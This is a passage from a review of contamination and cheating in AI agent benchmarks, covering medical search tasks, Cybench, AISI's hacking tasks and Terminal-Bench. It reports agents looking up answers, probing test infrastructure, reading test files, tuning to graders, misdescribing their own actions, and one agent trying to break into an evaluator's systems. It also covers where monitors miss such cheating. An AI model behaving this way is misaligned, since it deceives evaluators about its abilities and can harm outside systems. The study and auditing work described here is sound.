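Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at the whole web, using six sets of medical questions. They distinguished between search results that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both question and answer. A judge identified the last kind, and on one benchmark it found 83% of the cases that people had found, with no false alarms.

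Wang and colleagues' main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, found explicit answers to almost a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. Its provisional answers went from 19% to 79% correct one step after it found such a page, though part of that rise comes from counting steps with no answer yet as wrong. Search results that only pointed to a benchmark had no consistent effect. The agent did better on questions with such results in four of the benchmarks and worse in two, so counting them is a poor way to measure how much scores are inflated.

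The paper's headline figure, that contamination raises scores by up to 4%, looks too high because it appears to compare different sets of questions. It matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam and its score on the 77 for which no suspicious link appeared. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could have added two points at most.

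Seeing the answer online may not change an agent's result. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. As with the looked-up fixes on SWE-bench, the agent could have answered most of these questions anyway.

### What each control stops and what it costs

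Evaluators can filter what the agent sees, protect the answers, replace the web or replace the questions. A canary string is a unique marker that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that others can recognise copies and leave them out of training data.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Cost to realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking sites | Known copies of the benchmark | Copies elsewhere and newly created pages | Low, unless a blocked site also has legitimate sources |
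| Blocking search terms | Searches that name the benchmark; pages that repeat a question word for word | Paraphrases and translations | Low, though it may hide the article a question came from |
| Canary strings | Accidental training on marked copies | Copies without the marker | None |
| Encrypted or gated answers | Chance discovery by people, agents and web crawlers | Open copies that others post; agents that can decrypt the file | None for the agent, but outside researchers have more trouble getting the data |
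| Frozen copy of the web | Leaks outside the collection; changes in the web between runs | Answers the model has memorised | High, because the agent searches a small, fixed collection |
| Fresh questions | Memorised answers and existing leaks | Leaks that appear after release | Low, but the questions lean towards recent events |

The protections on the answers fail once somebody reposts the answers elsewhere. Users must request access to the official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found that other users had posted open copies, some with the canary string removed. Publishing logs helps outsiders check a result, but it can also spread the questions further.

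Filters work better when combined with a review of the logs. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of sites and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every log for signs that the agent had found the answer in a discussion of the test. People checked the flagged logs, and Anthropic counted the confirmed cases as wrong answers. A better version of this check later found three more cases and lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The small correction is reassuring, though no check of this kind can show how many cases it misses.

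Restricting an agent to approved sources helps prevent answer leakage only if the questions weren't drawn from those sources. Valyu, a commercial search agent that seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) concludes that a benchmark's creators cannot certify it as free of contamination during search, because leaks depend on the model, the tools and the date. Whoever runs the test therefore has to report the controls and the log review alongside each score. The paper does not count an instruction not to look for answers as a control, because such an instruction relies on the system under test to obey. The same issue arises with hacking tasks, whose solutions people often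 publish online.

#### Frozen copies of the web

Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus to test agents on BrowseComp questions without the live web. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it search for pages supporting every clue. Students spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and filling gaps. The researchers then added pages on related topics as distractors, bringing the total to 100,195 documents. They kept 830 of the 1,266 questions, dropping some because pages were unavailable or the evidence was incomplete. The remaining questions may therefore be easier to research than the original set.

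With a frozen collection, the evaluator also chooses the search engine, which greatly affects scores. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with one that matches by meaning. With Google's search on the live web, it scored 59.9%. A frozen copy allows fair comparisons between agents that use the same search engine, but its scores don't carry over directly to the open web.

It also allows experiments that would be impossible on the live web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports one in which researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer, leaving only the distractors. Six models had solved an average of 26.1% of the questions from memory, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. With only distractors to search, they solved 6.2%. The paper attributes the drop to agents often guessing an answer from memory and using search to confirm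 it. The distractors may also have misled them, and declining to answer without evidence would be sensible in many jobs.

#### Fresh questions

Memory is a problem for BrowseComp even without leaks. In the same study, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions without tools, again counting a question as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. The answers may have been in its training data, or its general knowledge may have been broad enough to produce them. Either way, the score partly measures what the model had learned before it searched.

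LiveBrowseComp has 335 new questions, each relying on at least one obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model tested scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. Each model's score dropped by 14 to 36 points. People did about equally well on both sets, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, which suggests that the new questions are not simply harder. They could still be harder for agents, for instance if search tools cover recent, obscure pages poorly.

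The order of the models changed too, but less than the paper implies. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp was 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese-language counterpart. GLM 5.1 led the open models on BrowseComp but was third among them on LiveBrowseComp, while DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last to second.

Fresh questions also lose their advantage over time. LiveBrowseComp is available on Hugging Face, and its facts can enter the training data of later models, so it would regularly need new questions to keep that advantage.

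## Cybench: how often agents cheat, and whether rules or restrictions stop them

Telling an agent not to look for a benchmark's answers is easy, but it works only if the agent obeys. Researchers have tested how far agents obey such rules on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that Zhang, Perry and colleagues introduced in *Cybench* (2024). Estimates of how often agents cheat on these puzzles range from 0.3% to 37%, partly because researchers have counted different things.

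The puzzles come from capture-the-flag competitions for human hackers. Competitors break into a vulnerable program or take apart files to reach a hidden string of characters called the flag. In many puzzles, a flawed encryption scheme protects the flag, and the competitor has to find the flaw.

The grader checks only whether the submitted flag is correct, not how the agent found it. Lucky guesses are not much of a problem. CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, found that every model it examined sometimes guessed at flags, but no guess ever succeeded. However, competitors and organisers often publish write-ups of their solutions after a competition, and some of these include the flag. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a flag accidentally included in a configuration file. An agent that can't hack can therefore pass a Cybench task, which is a failure of task validity.

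### Four measurements

In late 2025 CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. A language model flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed each successful case. Hamin and Edelman, who summarised the review for CAISI, report that agents passed by cheating in 0.3% of the Cybench logs, which they call a lower bound. Of the 11 models, GPT-5 had three cases, OpenAI's older o3 had one, and the other nine had no confirmed cases. In all four cases the agent had found the flag or a walkthrough online. CAISI had run the evaluations for other reasons, with different numbers of attempts per model, so the 0.3% depends on which models it happened to test and how often.

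*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites a second audit, Meerkat, which looked only at successful runs. Meerkat found that 16 of 464 such runs on Cybench (3.4%), from four models, had relied on published write-ups or on overwriting tests. Kouremetis and colleagues, who work at Dreadnode, a company that sells security products, found a far higher rate when they ran 22 models on Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty puzzles. When the instructions included no rule against cheating, 78 of the 210 passing runs (37.1%) involved it.

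The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating on its own hacking tasks rather than on Cybench. These tasks also require the agent to find a flag, and each has rules about what the agent may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8% of runs, and GPT-5.4 the highest, at 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between.

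| | What counted | Result | Out of | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes by cheating that people had confirmed | 0.3% | All Cybench runs | 11 |
| Meerkat | Passes that relied on write-ups or overwritten tests | 3.4% | 464 passing Cybench runs | 4 with cases |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes with any sign of cheating, no rule against it | 37.1% | 210 passing runs on 23 Cybench tasks | 22 |
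| AISI | Attempts, successful or not | 7.8% to 14.1% | All runs on AISI's own tasks | 5 |

### What accounts for the gaps

The Dreadnode figure is 37.1% of passing runs but 15.4% of all runs, the denominator CAISI used. The difference in denominators explains a factor of about 2.4 in the gap between Dreadnode and CAISI, and a gap of about fiftyfold remains. It explains none of the elevenfold gap between Dreadnode and Meerkat, because both used passing runs as the denominator.

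Kouremetis and colleagues say the difference is partly because they counted failed attempts, but that can't explain the 37.1%, which includes only passes. They also suggest that earlier evaluators may have suppressed cheating by telling agents not to do it. This seems wrong for CAISI, since NIST acknowledges that its old Cybench instructions did not forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs.

Web access is a more likely reason, because the Dreadnode agents had purpose-built tools for searching and reading the web, while CAISI's agents reached it through general programming tools. The definitions of cheating also differed. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search for a puzzle's solution as cheating even if it returned nothing, so some of their 78 passes may not have depended on the search. CAISI counted a case only if the agent had solved the task that way.

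The models also differed. CAISI's four cases came from two of the newer and more capable models in its logs, and nearly all of Dreadnode's models are newer still. Only DeepSeek's R1-0528 appears in both studies. Neither study found it looking up a solution, though it solved almost nothing in the Dreadnode tests. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Applying CAISI's stricter definition to the Dreadnode logs would be an easy first step.

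AISI's rates are easier to reconcile with Dreadnode's, because AISI's tasks come with rules and Dreadnode tested agents both with and without them. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of AISI's runs. In Dreadnode's tests, it tried on 56.5% of tasks with no rule and 8.7% under the strictest rule. AISI's rates for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also fall between Dreadnode's extremes. The agreement is only rough because the tasks and definitions differ.

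AISI's rates describe how agents behaved, not how much their scores were inflated. The institute reads logs by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected those results. For this study, it used a language model to label the logs, after several rounds of changes to reduce false alarms. It checked the labels against cheating that people had already found, but its post does not include a figure for how much the model missed. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds.

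### Three prompts, 22 models

The Dreadnode team ran every model on every task three times, each time with a different prompt. The first prompt didn't mention cheating. The second told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the solution online or reading the flag from the test's infrastructure. The third warned that the test was monitored, listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure for any of them. Each agent had up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

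The researchers audited all 1,518 runs this produced. They left 23 out of the results because Grok 4.20 kept stopping under the second prompt without attempting the task.

| | No rule | Rule | Rule with a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in the results | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Passed | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
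| Tried to cheat, whether or not they passed | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Runs with searches for solutions online | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs with probing of the test's infrastructure | 15 | 29 | 20 |

With no rule, agents passed 210 of 506 runs (41.5%). The auditors saw signs of cheating in 78 of those passes (37.1%) and none in the other 132, which make up 26.1% of all runs. Kouremetis and colleagues call this 26.1% the solve rate and recommend that evaluators always report it next to the pass rate. The two rates differ widely for some models. GPT-5.4, for example, passed ten tasks but only two without cheating, which the paper describes as a fivefold inflation of its score.

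These 78 passes are unearned, apart from any in which the search found nothing useful. The 26.1% of tasks that agents solved without cheating understates what they could do honestly, because they solved 34% to 36% without cheating once a rule discouraged it. When told simply to solve the puzzles legitimately, GPT-5.4 went from two clean passes to nine. Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight to 20, and none of its passing runs showed any sign of cheating. Compared with what agents could solve honestly under a rule, cheating raised the average score by about 6 or 7 points, less than half of the 15.4. In Jain's tests on SWE-bench Pro, agents also looked up many fixes that they could have worked out themselves.

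Five tasks account for 40 of the 78 passes with cheating. Half of those 40 came from three tasks that agents solved honestly only once across all three prompts. The other half came from two tasks that no agent solved honestly without a rule, though several did with one.

#### Did the rules work?

Both rules reduced cheating, and the stricter one reduced it more. Claude Opus 4.8 had tried to cheat on 65.2% of tasks, the highest rate of any model, but made no attempts when threatened with failure. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating under that threat. Grok 4.20's attempt rate fell only from 52.2% to 43.5%, and Qwen3 Coder Next's stayed at 17.4% throughout.

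A few models cheated more after being told not to. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on seven tasks with no rule, 16 with the milder rule and none with the threat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a shorter version of the paper on the company's website, says the prompts backfired for four models, but the full paper treats these rises as noise. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and the researchers estimate that two identical sets of runs could differ by about four tasks out of 23. Gemini's rise is larger than that, but it coincided with unusually long sessions and is not statistically significant once the researchers correct for the number of comparisons.

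The kind of cheating also changed. Searches for solutions fell by 84%, while probing of the test's infrastructure rose slightly, from 15 runs to 20. Seven models that had never probed the infrastructure began to do so under the strictest prompt. The paper suggests that the prompt redirected some of their cheating, but a change of five runs in 506 is weak evidence for that. A safer conclusion is that the rules greatly reduced web searches but did little to stop probing.

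The paper also states that the rules did not measurably reduce performance, but that may not be true of the threatening prompt. Opus 4.8 passed 20 tasks under the milder rule and 14 under the threatening one, with no cheating detected in either set of passes. A drop of six is more than the researchers would expect from chance in a single model, though one such drop among 22 models is not surprising.

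All of these counts depend on how the logs were audited. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every log. The researchers checked several hundred logs by hand and found that it tended to miss cheating in logs of more than 100 messages, and the average log had about 111. They added a program that searched for suspicious patterns, had the judge reconsider wherever the two disagreed, and sent unresolved cases to a person. They did not measure the judge's precision or recall on these tasks, relying instead on earlier work that some of them had co-written. The strictest prompt also listed much the same actions that the program searched for, so an agent that switched to another form of cheating would have been harder to catch. The fall to 8.5% may therefore be slightly overstated.

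Dreadnode ran the tests on its own commercial platform and has a business interest in the finding that security evaluations need closer auditing. But the paper reports results by model and task, so readers can check the arithmetic.

### Asking the agent, or reading its reasoning

AISI asked agents whether they had cheated and found the answers unreliable. Models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often reported the action accurately but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules. An admission is therefore a good reason to read the log, but evaluators can't skip the log just because an agent denies cheating.

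A model's written reasoning is not much better evidence of cheating. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating, because it decides when to reason at length. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. AISI could not do this analysis for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning, a limit that most outside evaluators would also face.

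Agents sometimes cheated even after reasoning explicitly about the rules. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then go ahead. In the Dreadnode tests, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a write-up, noted that it should not read it and returned to the puzzle. About 80 messages later, still stuck, it looked up the solution and passed. Under the strictest prompt, agents tried to cheat in about 43 runs, but the auditors found only seven in which the agent mentioned the rule before breaking it, so searching only for such remarks would have missed most of the cheating.

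An agent's actions are better evidence than its account of them. AISI's monitor reads both, but AISI still combines the monitor with manual review. AISI warns that this takes time evaluators may not have before a release, and that in the worst case cheating can invalidate a test, as it largely did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Two errors in the set-up

An agent's response to an evaluator's mistake can be hard to interpret. AISI misconfigured one of its tasks, which made it impossible to complete. The agent persistently tried to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI acknowledges that it could have succeeded against weaker defences.

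This run would have counted as an ordinary failure in a pass rate, although no agent could have passed. Impossible tasks may also provoke cheating that a working task would not, and the Dreadnode results offer some support for this. On the three tasks that agents almost never solved honestly, between 64% and 86% of the models tried to cheat when there was no rule against it. On the three tasks with the fewest cheating attempts overall, at most 9% did. Checking that every task has a solution could therefore reduce cheating as well as correct the score.

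The other error made a test easier by giving the agents more access at the start than AISI intended. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that AISI built with stronger defences than its earlier ones and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 12 out of 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

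Using that access was not cheating, since it was part of the environment the agents were given. The runs show what the models can do from that starting point, but not whether they would have succeeded from the intended one. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. If it had the same extra access, the access alone was not enough to solve the task, and the comparison between the models still holds. Only a rerun with the error corrected would show how much the access helped.

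### Rules and technical restrictions

Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that prompts are a useful first layer but can't replace environment controls. That is probably right, but their experiment doesn't test it because they didn't run the same tasks with web access blocked. The nearest comparison they cite is Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, in which a more secure environment cut exploits by 87.7%. Dreadnode's strictest prompt cut passes with cheating by 86%. Thaman's tasks had no internet access and involved other kinds of cheating, so the similar percentages don't show that the two approaches work equally well.

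The better argument for restrictions is that they make comparisons between models fairer. Blocking a website stops every agent from using it, whereas a rule stops only the agents that follow it. Under Dreadnode's strictest prompt, three of Grok 4.20's four passes involved cheating, while all 14 of Opus 4.8's were clean, a difference that pass rates alone would not show.

Restrictions can block legitimate research. CAISI saw agents consult documentation during hacking tasks and use a public database of factored numbers to solve encryption puzzles, as a human competitor might. Its list of approved sites keeps such sources available only if someone included them. Restrictions also don't remove a flag left in the environment. CTFusion, another benchmark, which Kouremetis and colleagues cite, uses live competitions because its creators argue that only unreleased puzzles offer a lasting fix. However,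 such puzzles age just as LiveBrowseComp's questions do.

Agents need some access, so evaluators still need rules to define its limits. NIST advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce and no others. One of its earlier prompts, for a different hacking benchmark, forbade agents from looking up any additional details of a vulnerability, even though CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the source code. Rewriting such prompts also reduced false alarms in the log review, because the reviewing models had clearer rules to apply.

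NIST recommends that evaluators then enforce the rules. People can find and discard the affected runs if violations are rare, or the grader can include a judge that fails any run that breaks a rule if they are common. CAISI found that using several reviewing models gave more consistent verdicts than using one, and that the models did better when they were told whether the agent had passed and how the task's author meant it to be solved. CAISI also recommends that benchmarks specify what access agents should have. It had to read other evaluators' published logs to learn that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access.

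Few developers seem to do this for hacking tests. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed reports from the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of the companies evaluate hacking ability, but none of them says it checked those results for cheating. Anthropic described Cybench as "saturated" after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every task. In the Dreadnode tests without a rule, the same model passed 20 of 23 tasks, and five of those passes showed signs of cheating. Readers can't tell whether an unaudited score is inflated, which depends heavily on whether the agent could reach the web.

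Isolation also protects people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for a benchmark's solutions. That October, US agencies led by CISA and the NSA published voluntary guidance on securing test environments. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. An instruction in the prompt is not enough to protect outsiders, because a single agent that ignores it can do the damage.

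### When an unforeseen solution counts

Failing an agent for finding an unplanned way in can seem odd, because hackers are supposed to do that. A real attacker would also use a search engine, and NIST accepts that full web access is sometimes the most realistic way to measure the most a model can do.

This is a good defence of an agent that breaks into its assigned target by an unexpected route. CAISI's reviewing models at first wrongly flagged many solutions to capture-the-flag tasks, where there can be several ways to reach the flag. The Dreadnode judge was told to consider where an action was aimed. Extracting the flag from the target was legitimate, even by an unplanned method, but searching the agent's own environment for it was not.

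Write-ups are different, because a new target doesn't come with one. In one Dreadnode run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on a puzzle for more than 200 messages before it found a write-up, adapted the method and passed. A pass on Cybench is supposed to mean that the model could discover the attack itself, but this run shows only that it could carry out an attack someone else had described. That is still useful to know, because real attackers often reuse published methods.

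An attempt to break into the evaluator's own systems is also evidence of ability, arguably of a more worrying kind. Evaluators can mark the run as failed and still report the attempt as a separate finding, as AISI did with its impossible task. They can also design tasks in which any route through the target counts. Zero Energy had no intended solution to bypass and no planted weakness for anyone to write up, so AISI did not have to decide whether to accept an unexpected way in.

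## Terminal-Bench 2: test files, scaffolds and computing limits

In the Cybench studies, the evaluators chose the scaffold and ran the agents themselves. In Terminal-Bench 2, outside teams choose the scaffold, run their own agents and submit the results to a public leaderboard. A team that wants first place therefore controls much of its own test, including what the agent can read and how much time and memory it gets.

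The benchmark has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, such as speeding up a database query or fitting a statistical model. Each task consists of an instruction, a container (a sealed-off Linux system with the necessary files), a reference solution, a test script, and limits on processor use, memory and time (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, *Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). After the agent stops, the script checks only the container's final state, and every test must succeed for the agent to pass.

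In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) presented the benchmark as a harder, better-checked replacement for a first version that had some unreliable tasks. One task involved downloading a YouTube video, and a working solution could fail the next day because YouTube kept changing its bot defences.

### Answers supplied by the scaffold

The 2026 audit *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* reported that the top entry on the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard, which scored 82.9%, had read the test files in 415 of 429 runs. Those files should not have been accessible. An agent that reads them learns exactly what the test script will check, and may be able to pass without doing the task. The count doesn't show how many passes depended on the files.

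The maintainers of Terminal-Bench explain that Pilot, an agent from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's test folder as part of its own set-up. The model had not broken into anything. QuantFlow told the maintainers that the upload step was left in by accident from its automated testing code. The audit found that other leading entries had also received answers from their scaffolds. OB-1, an agent from OpenBlock Labs, had encrypted solutions inside its program, and the company has apologised for this.

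Terminal-Bench's rules treat this kind of leakage differently from exploits by the model. If a model exploits a loophole, for instance by finding a solution online, the maintainers call it "reward hacking" and that run scores zero. They reserve "cheating" for cases where the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about specific tasks, and they then take down the whole entry. The distinction makes sense. A model that searches for solutions may do so in any scaffold, so the behavior is evidence about the model. If the scaffold gives the model a file with task information, the model may be working normally when it reads it, but none of the entry's scores can then be trusted.

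It can be hard to tell whether the scaffold supplied an answer or the agent found it during the run. ForgeCode's agent begins each run by writing itself a notes file, AGENTS.md. The audit counted this as the scaffold supplying answers. Terminal-Bench's maintainers say that the agent had several times downloaded the solution from the internet and copied it into the notes. They set the scores for those runs to zero but did not remove the entry.

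The maintainers now require a log for every passing run, and a judge reads every log. Submitters can challenge its verdicts, and the maintainers promised to publish the judge so that teams can check their own entries first. The judge should catch an agent that opens a test folder or downloads a solution. It is less certain to catch solutions hidden in a scaffold's code, because a log need not show where the agent's commands came from. The check also depends on submitters providing complete logs. To detect leakage by developers, the maintainers rely on automatic checks of each entry's settings and on other people noticing it.

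### Memory, time and token limits

OB-1 had broken a different rule the year before. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes how OpenBlock Labs gave its agent 30 minutes for every task in the first version of the benchmark, where the limit for most tasks was five. This raised the limit on 75 tasks, lowered it on three and left two unchanged. The maintainers compared this to giving one student more time in an exam. They accepted that the company had acted in good faith, and OB-1 returned to first place after a rerun with the correct limits.

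Anthropic discovered the effect of memory limits by accident. Its Terminal-Bench scores did not match the leaderboard's, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of hosting faults, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system reserved the recommended memory for each container and shut the container down the moment it used more, whereas the leaderboard's hosting allowed brief overruns. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model and scaffold under six settings, from strict enforcement to no cap.

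| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Under 2 points higher, within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Errors fell by 5.3 points and the score rose by 6, but most of that rise did not come from preventing crashes. Tripling the resources prevented most of the crashes but had little effect on the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap prevented few further crashes but added almost 4 points, because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. For example, when the task is to fit a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science tools. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other AI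 models write the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher ceiling, with scores at the two levels differing by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount met that condition. Memory mattered less on SWE-bench, where five times as much added only 1.5 points. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the set-ups match. Chance alone can produce a gap of that size. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6 points, depending on which run they picked.

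Time limits can have much larger effects. In an earlier version of their study, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that switching from Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to Terminus-2 lowered the score of GPT-5.4 mini by 30 points and that of the larger GPT-5.4 by 20. Much of this was due to a difference in speed. With more time, the gap shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini and disappeared for GPT-5.4. More than half of all failed runs on the revised benchmark ended because time ran out, although many of those agents might have failed anyway.

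Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), in eight of these either the reference solution or a valid one from a leading model could not finish reliably within the resource limits. The researchers raised the limits to at least about 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. They also corrected instructions that didn't match the tests and repaired tasks that had broken when outside software changed. On the repaired benchmark, version 2.1, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold gained 12.1 points, the most of any agent. The ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed, and none moved more than three places.

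#### How many tokens are enough?

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, argues that token limits also make evaluations understate ability. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro by about 25%. Terminal-Bench scores were still rising at ten times the usual budget.

The technical paper behind the post suggests the problem is smaller, at least for Terminal-Bench. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 86 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. They estimated that the limits in published tests correspond to between 932,000 and 7.3 million tokens, so "ten times the usual budget" is true only at the lower end. Raising the limit from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added only 1.3 points on average. All six models were still improving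 at 10 million, but the paper set the threshold for improvement at only one point per tenfold increase in tokens.

Unlike in ordinary tests, the agents in this study could also submit up to 999 times, and a run counted as a pass if any submission was correct. Submissions after the first added 10.4 points on Terminal-Bench. In half of the runs, the harness showed the agent whether each submission was correct, which few real users could do.

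AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models have an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. Models also appear to have improved faster at the higher limit, where the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. Extra tokens didn't help on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where every model stopped improving within the usual limit.

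#### When a limit is fair

A ten-minute limit is fair if a company wants to know what an agent can repair in ten minutes, because speed is then part of the ability being tested. But if a safety institute wants to know the most a model can do, a score that is still rising at the limit is only a lower bound.

Other limits are unfair on either reading. No agent can show its speed if the correct solution takes longer than the time limit, or if the harness kills its container over a brief spike in memory use. Clock time also includes delays at the company hosting the model. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but it has not measured the effect. A token limit avoids this problem but ignores how fast the agent works.

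The maintainers have since made the limits much looser. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, they followed Anthropic's method of running tasks with ample resources to find settings that did not affect the results. Every task now has a limit of 8 hours, and leading models rarely run out of time. With looser limits, the score alone is also a weaker measure of efficiency. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Under the benchmark's new numbering system, any change to the resources produces a new major version, and teams must run their agents again.

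### Detecting unearned passes

Looser limits can correct scores that are too low, but finding scores that are too high requires checking the runs that passed. In September, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, published a method for this in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. It starts from the logs of passing runs, whereas some other researchers search benchmarks for flaws before any agent has exploited them.

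1. A program scans each log for signs of a shortcut, such as commands that read a project's commit history, visits to outside websites or access to grading files. If the agent looked at old commits, the program also compares what it saw with what it submitted.
2. A judge reads the log together with these flags, the grader's output and the agent's submission. It treats the pass as legitimate unless it finds evidence to the contrary.
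3. A second judge takes the opposite side. If the first accepted the pass, the second tries to establish a violation without knowing the first verdict. If the first rejected the pass, the second sees its reasoning and tests whether the evidence holds up.
4. If the two disagree, a different model makes the final decision.

Every pass goes to the judges, even if the program has flagged nothing. Disagreement between judges changed the verdict in 7.9% of cases.

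The judges divide unearned passes into two groups. The first is violations, which require direct evidence that the agent knowingly used a specific shortcut and that the shortcut affected the grade or was meant to. The second is passes that fall short of the task without such evidence, such as when an agent writes working tests but puts them in the wrong file.

In two Terminal-Bench runs, agents tuned their work to the grader, but the judges called only one of the runs a violation. In that run, GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a program that battles others inside a simulator. It discovered that the simulator derived its random numbers from the competing programs' code, so it added a meaningless value to one instruction, tried a range of values and kept the one that gave the best results. In the other run, GPT-5.5 had to write a program that reproduces an image. It added a correction for parts of a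 single row of pixels, which raised the similarity from 0.988 to 0.994, just past the required 0.99. The judges marked this pass as unearned but not as a violation.

#### Rates on five benchmarks

Luo and colleagues applied the method to 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.1, MCP Atlas (which tests the use of outside tools), SWE Atlas TW (in which agents write software tests) and Agents' Last Exam (which includes engineering work). For each benchmark, the table gives the lowest and highest rates among the models, as a share of tasks that other models from the same company had also passed.

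| Benchmark | Models | Violations | All unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 6 | 0% to 73.5% | 4.2% to 73.5% |
| MCP Atlas | 6 | 0% to 3.8% | 0.5% to 5.4% |
| SWE Atlas TW | 6 | 0% to 10.0% | 0% to 14.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 7 | 0% to 12.8% | 0% to 12.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 4 | 4.2% to 12.5% | 4.2% to 47.6% |

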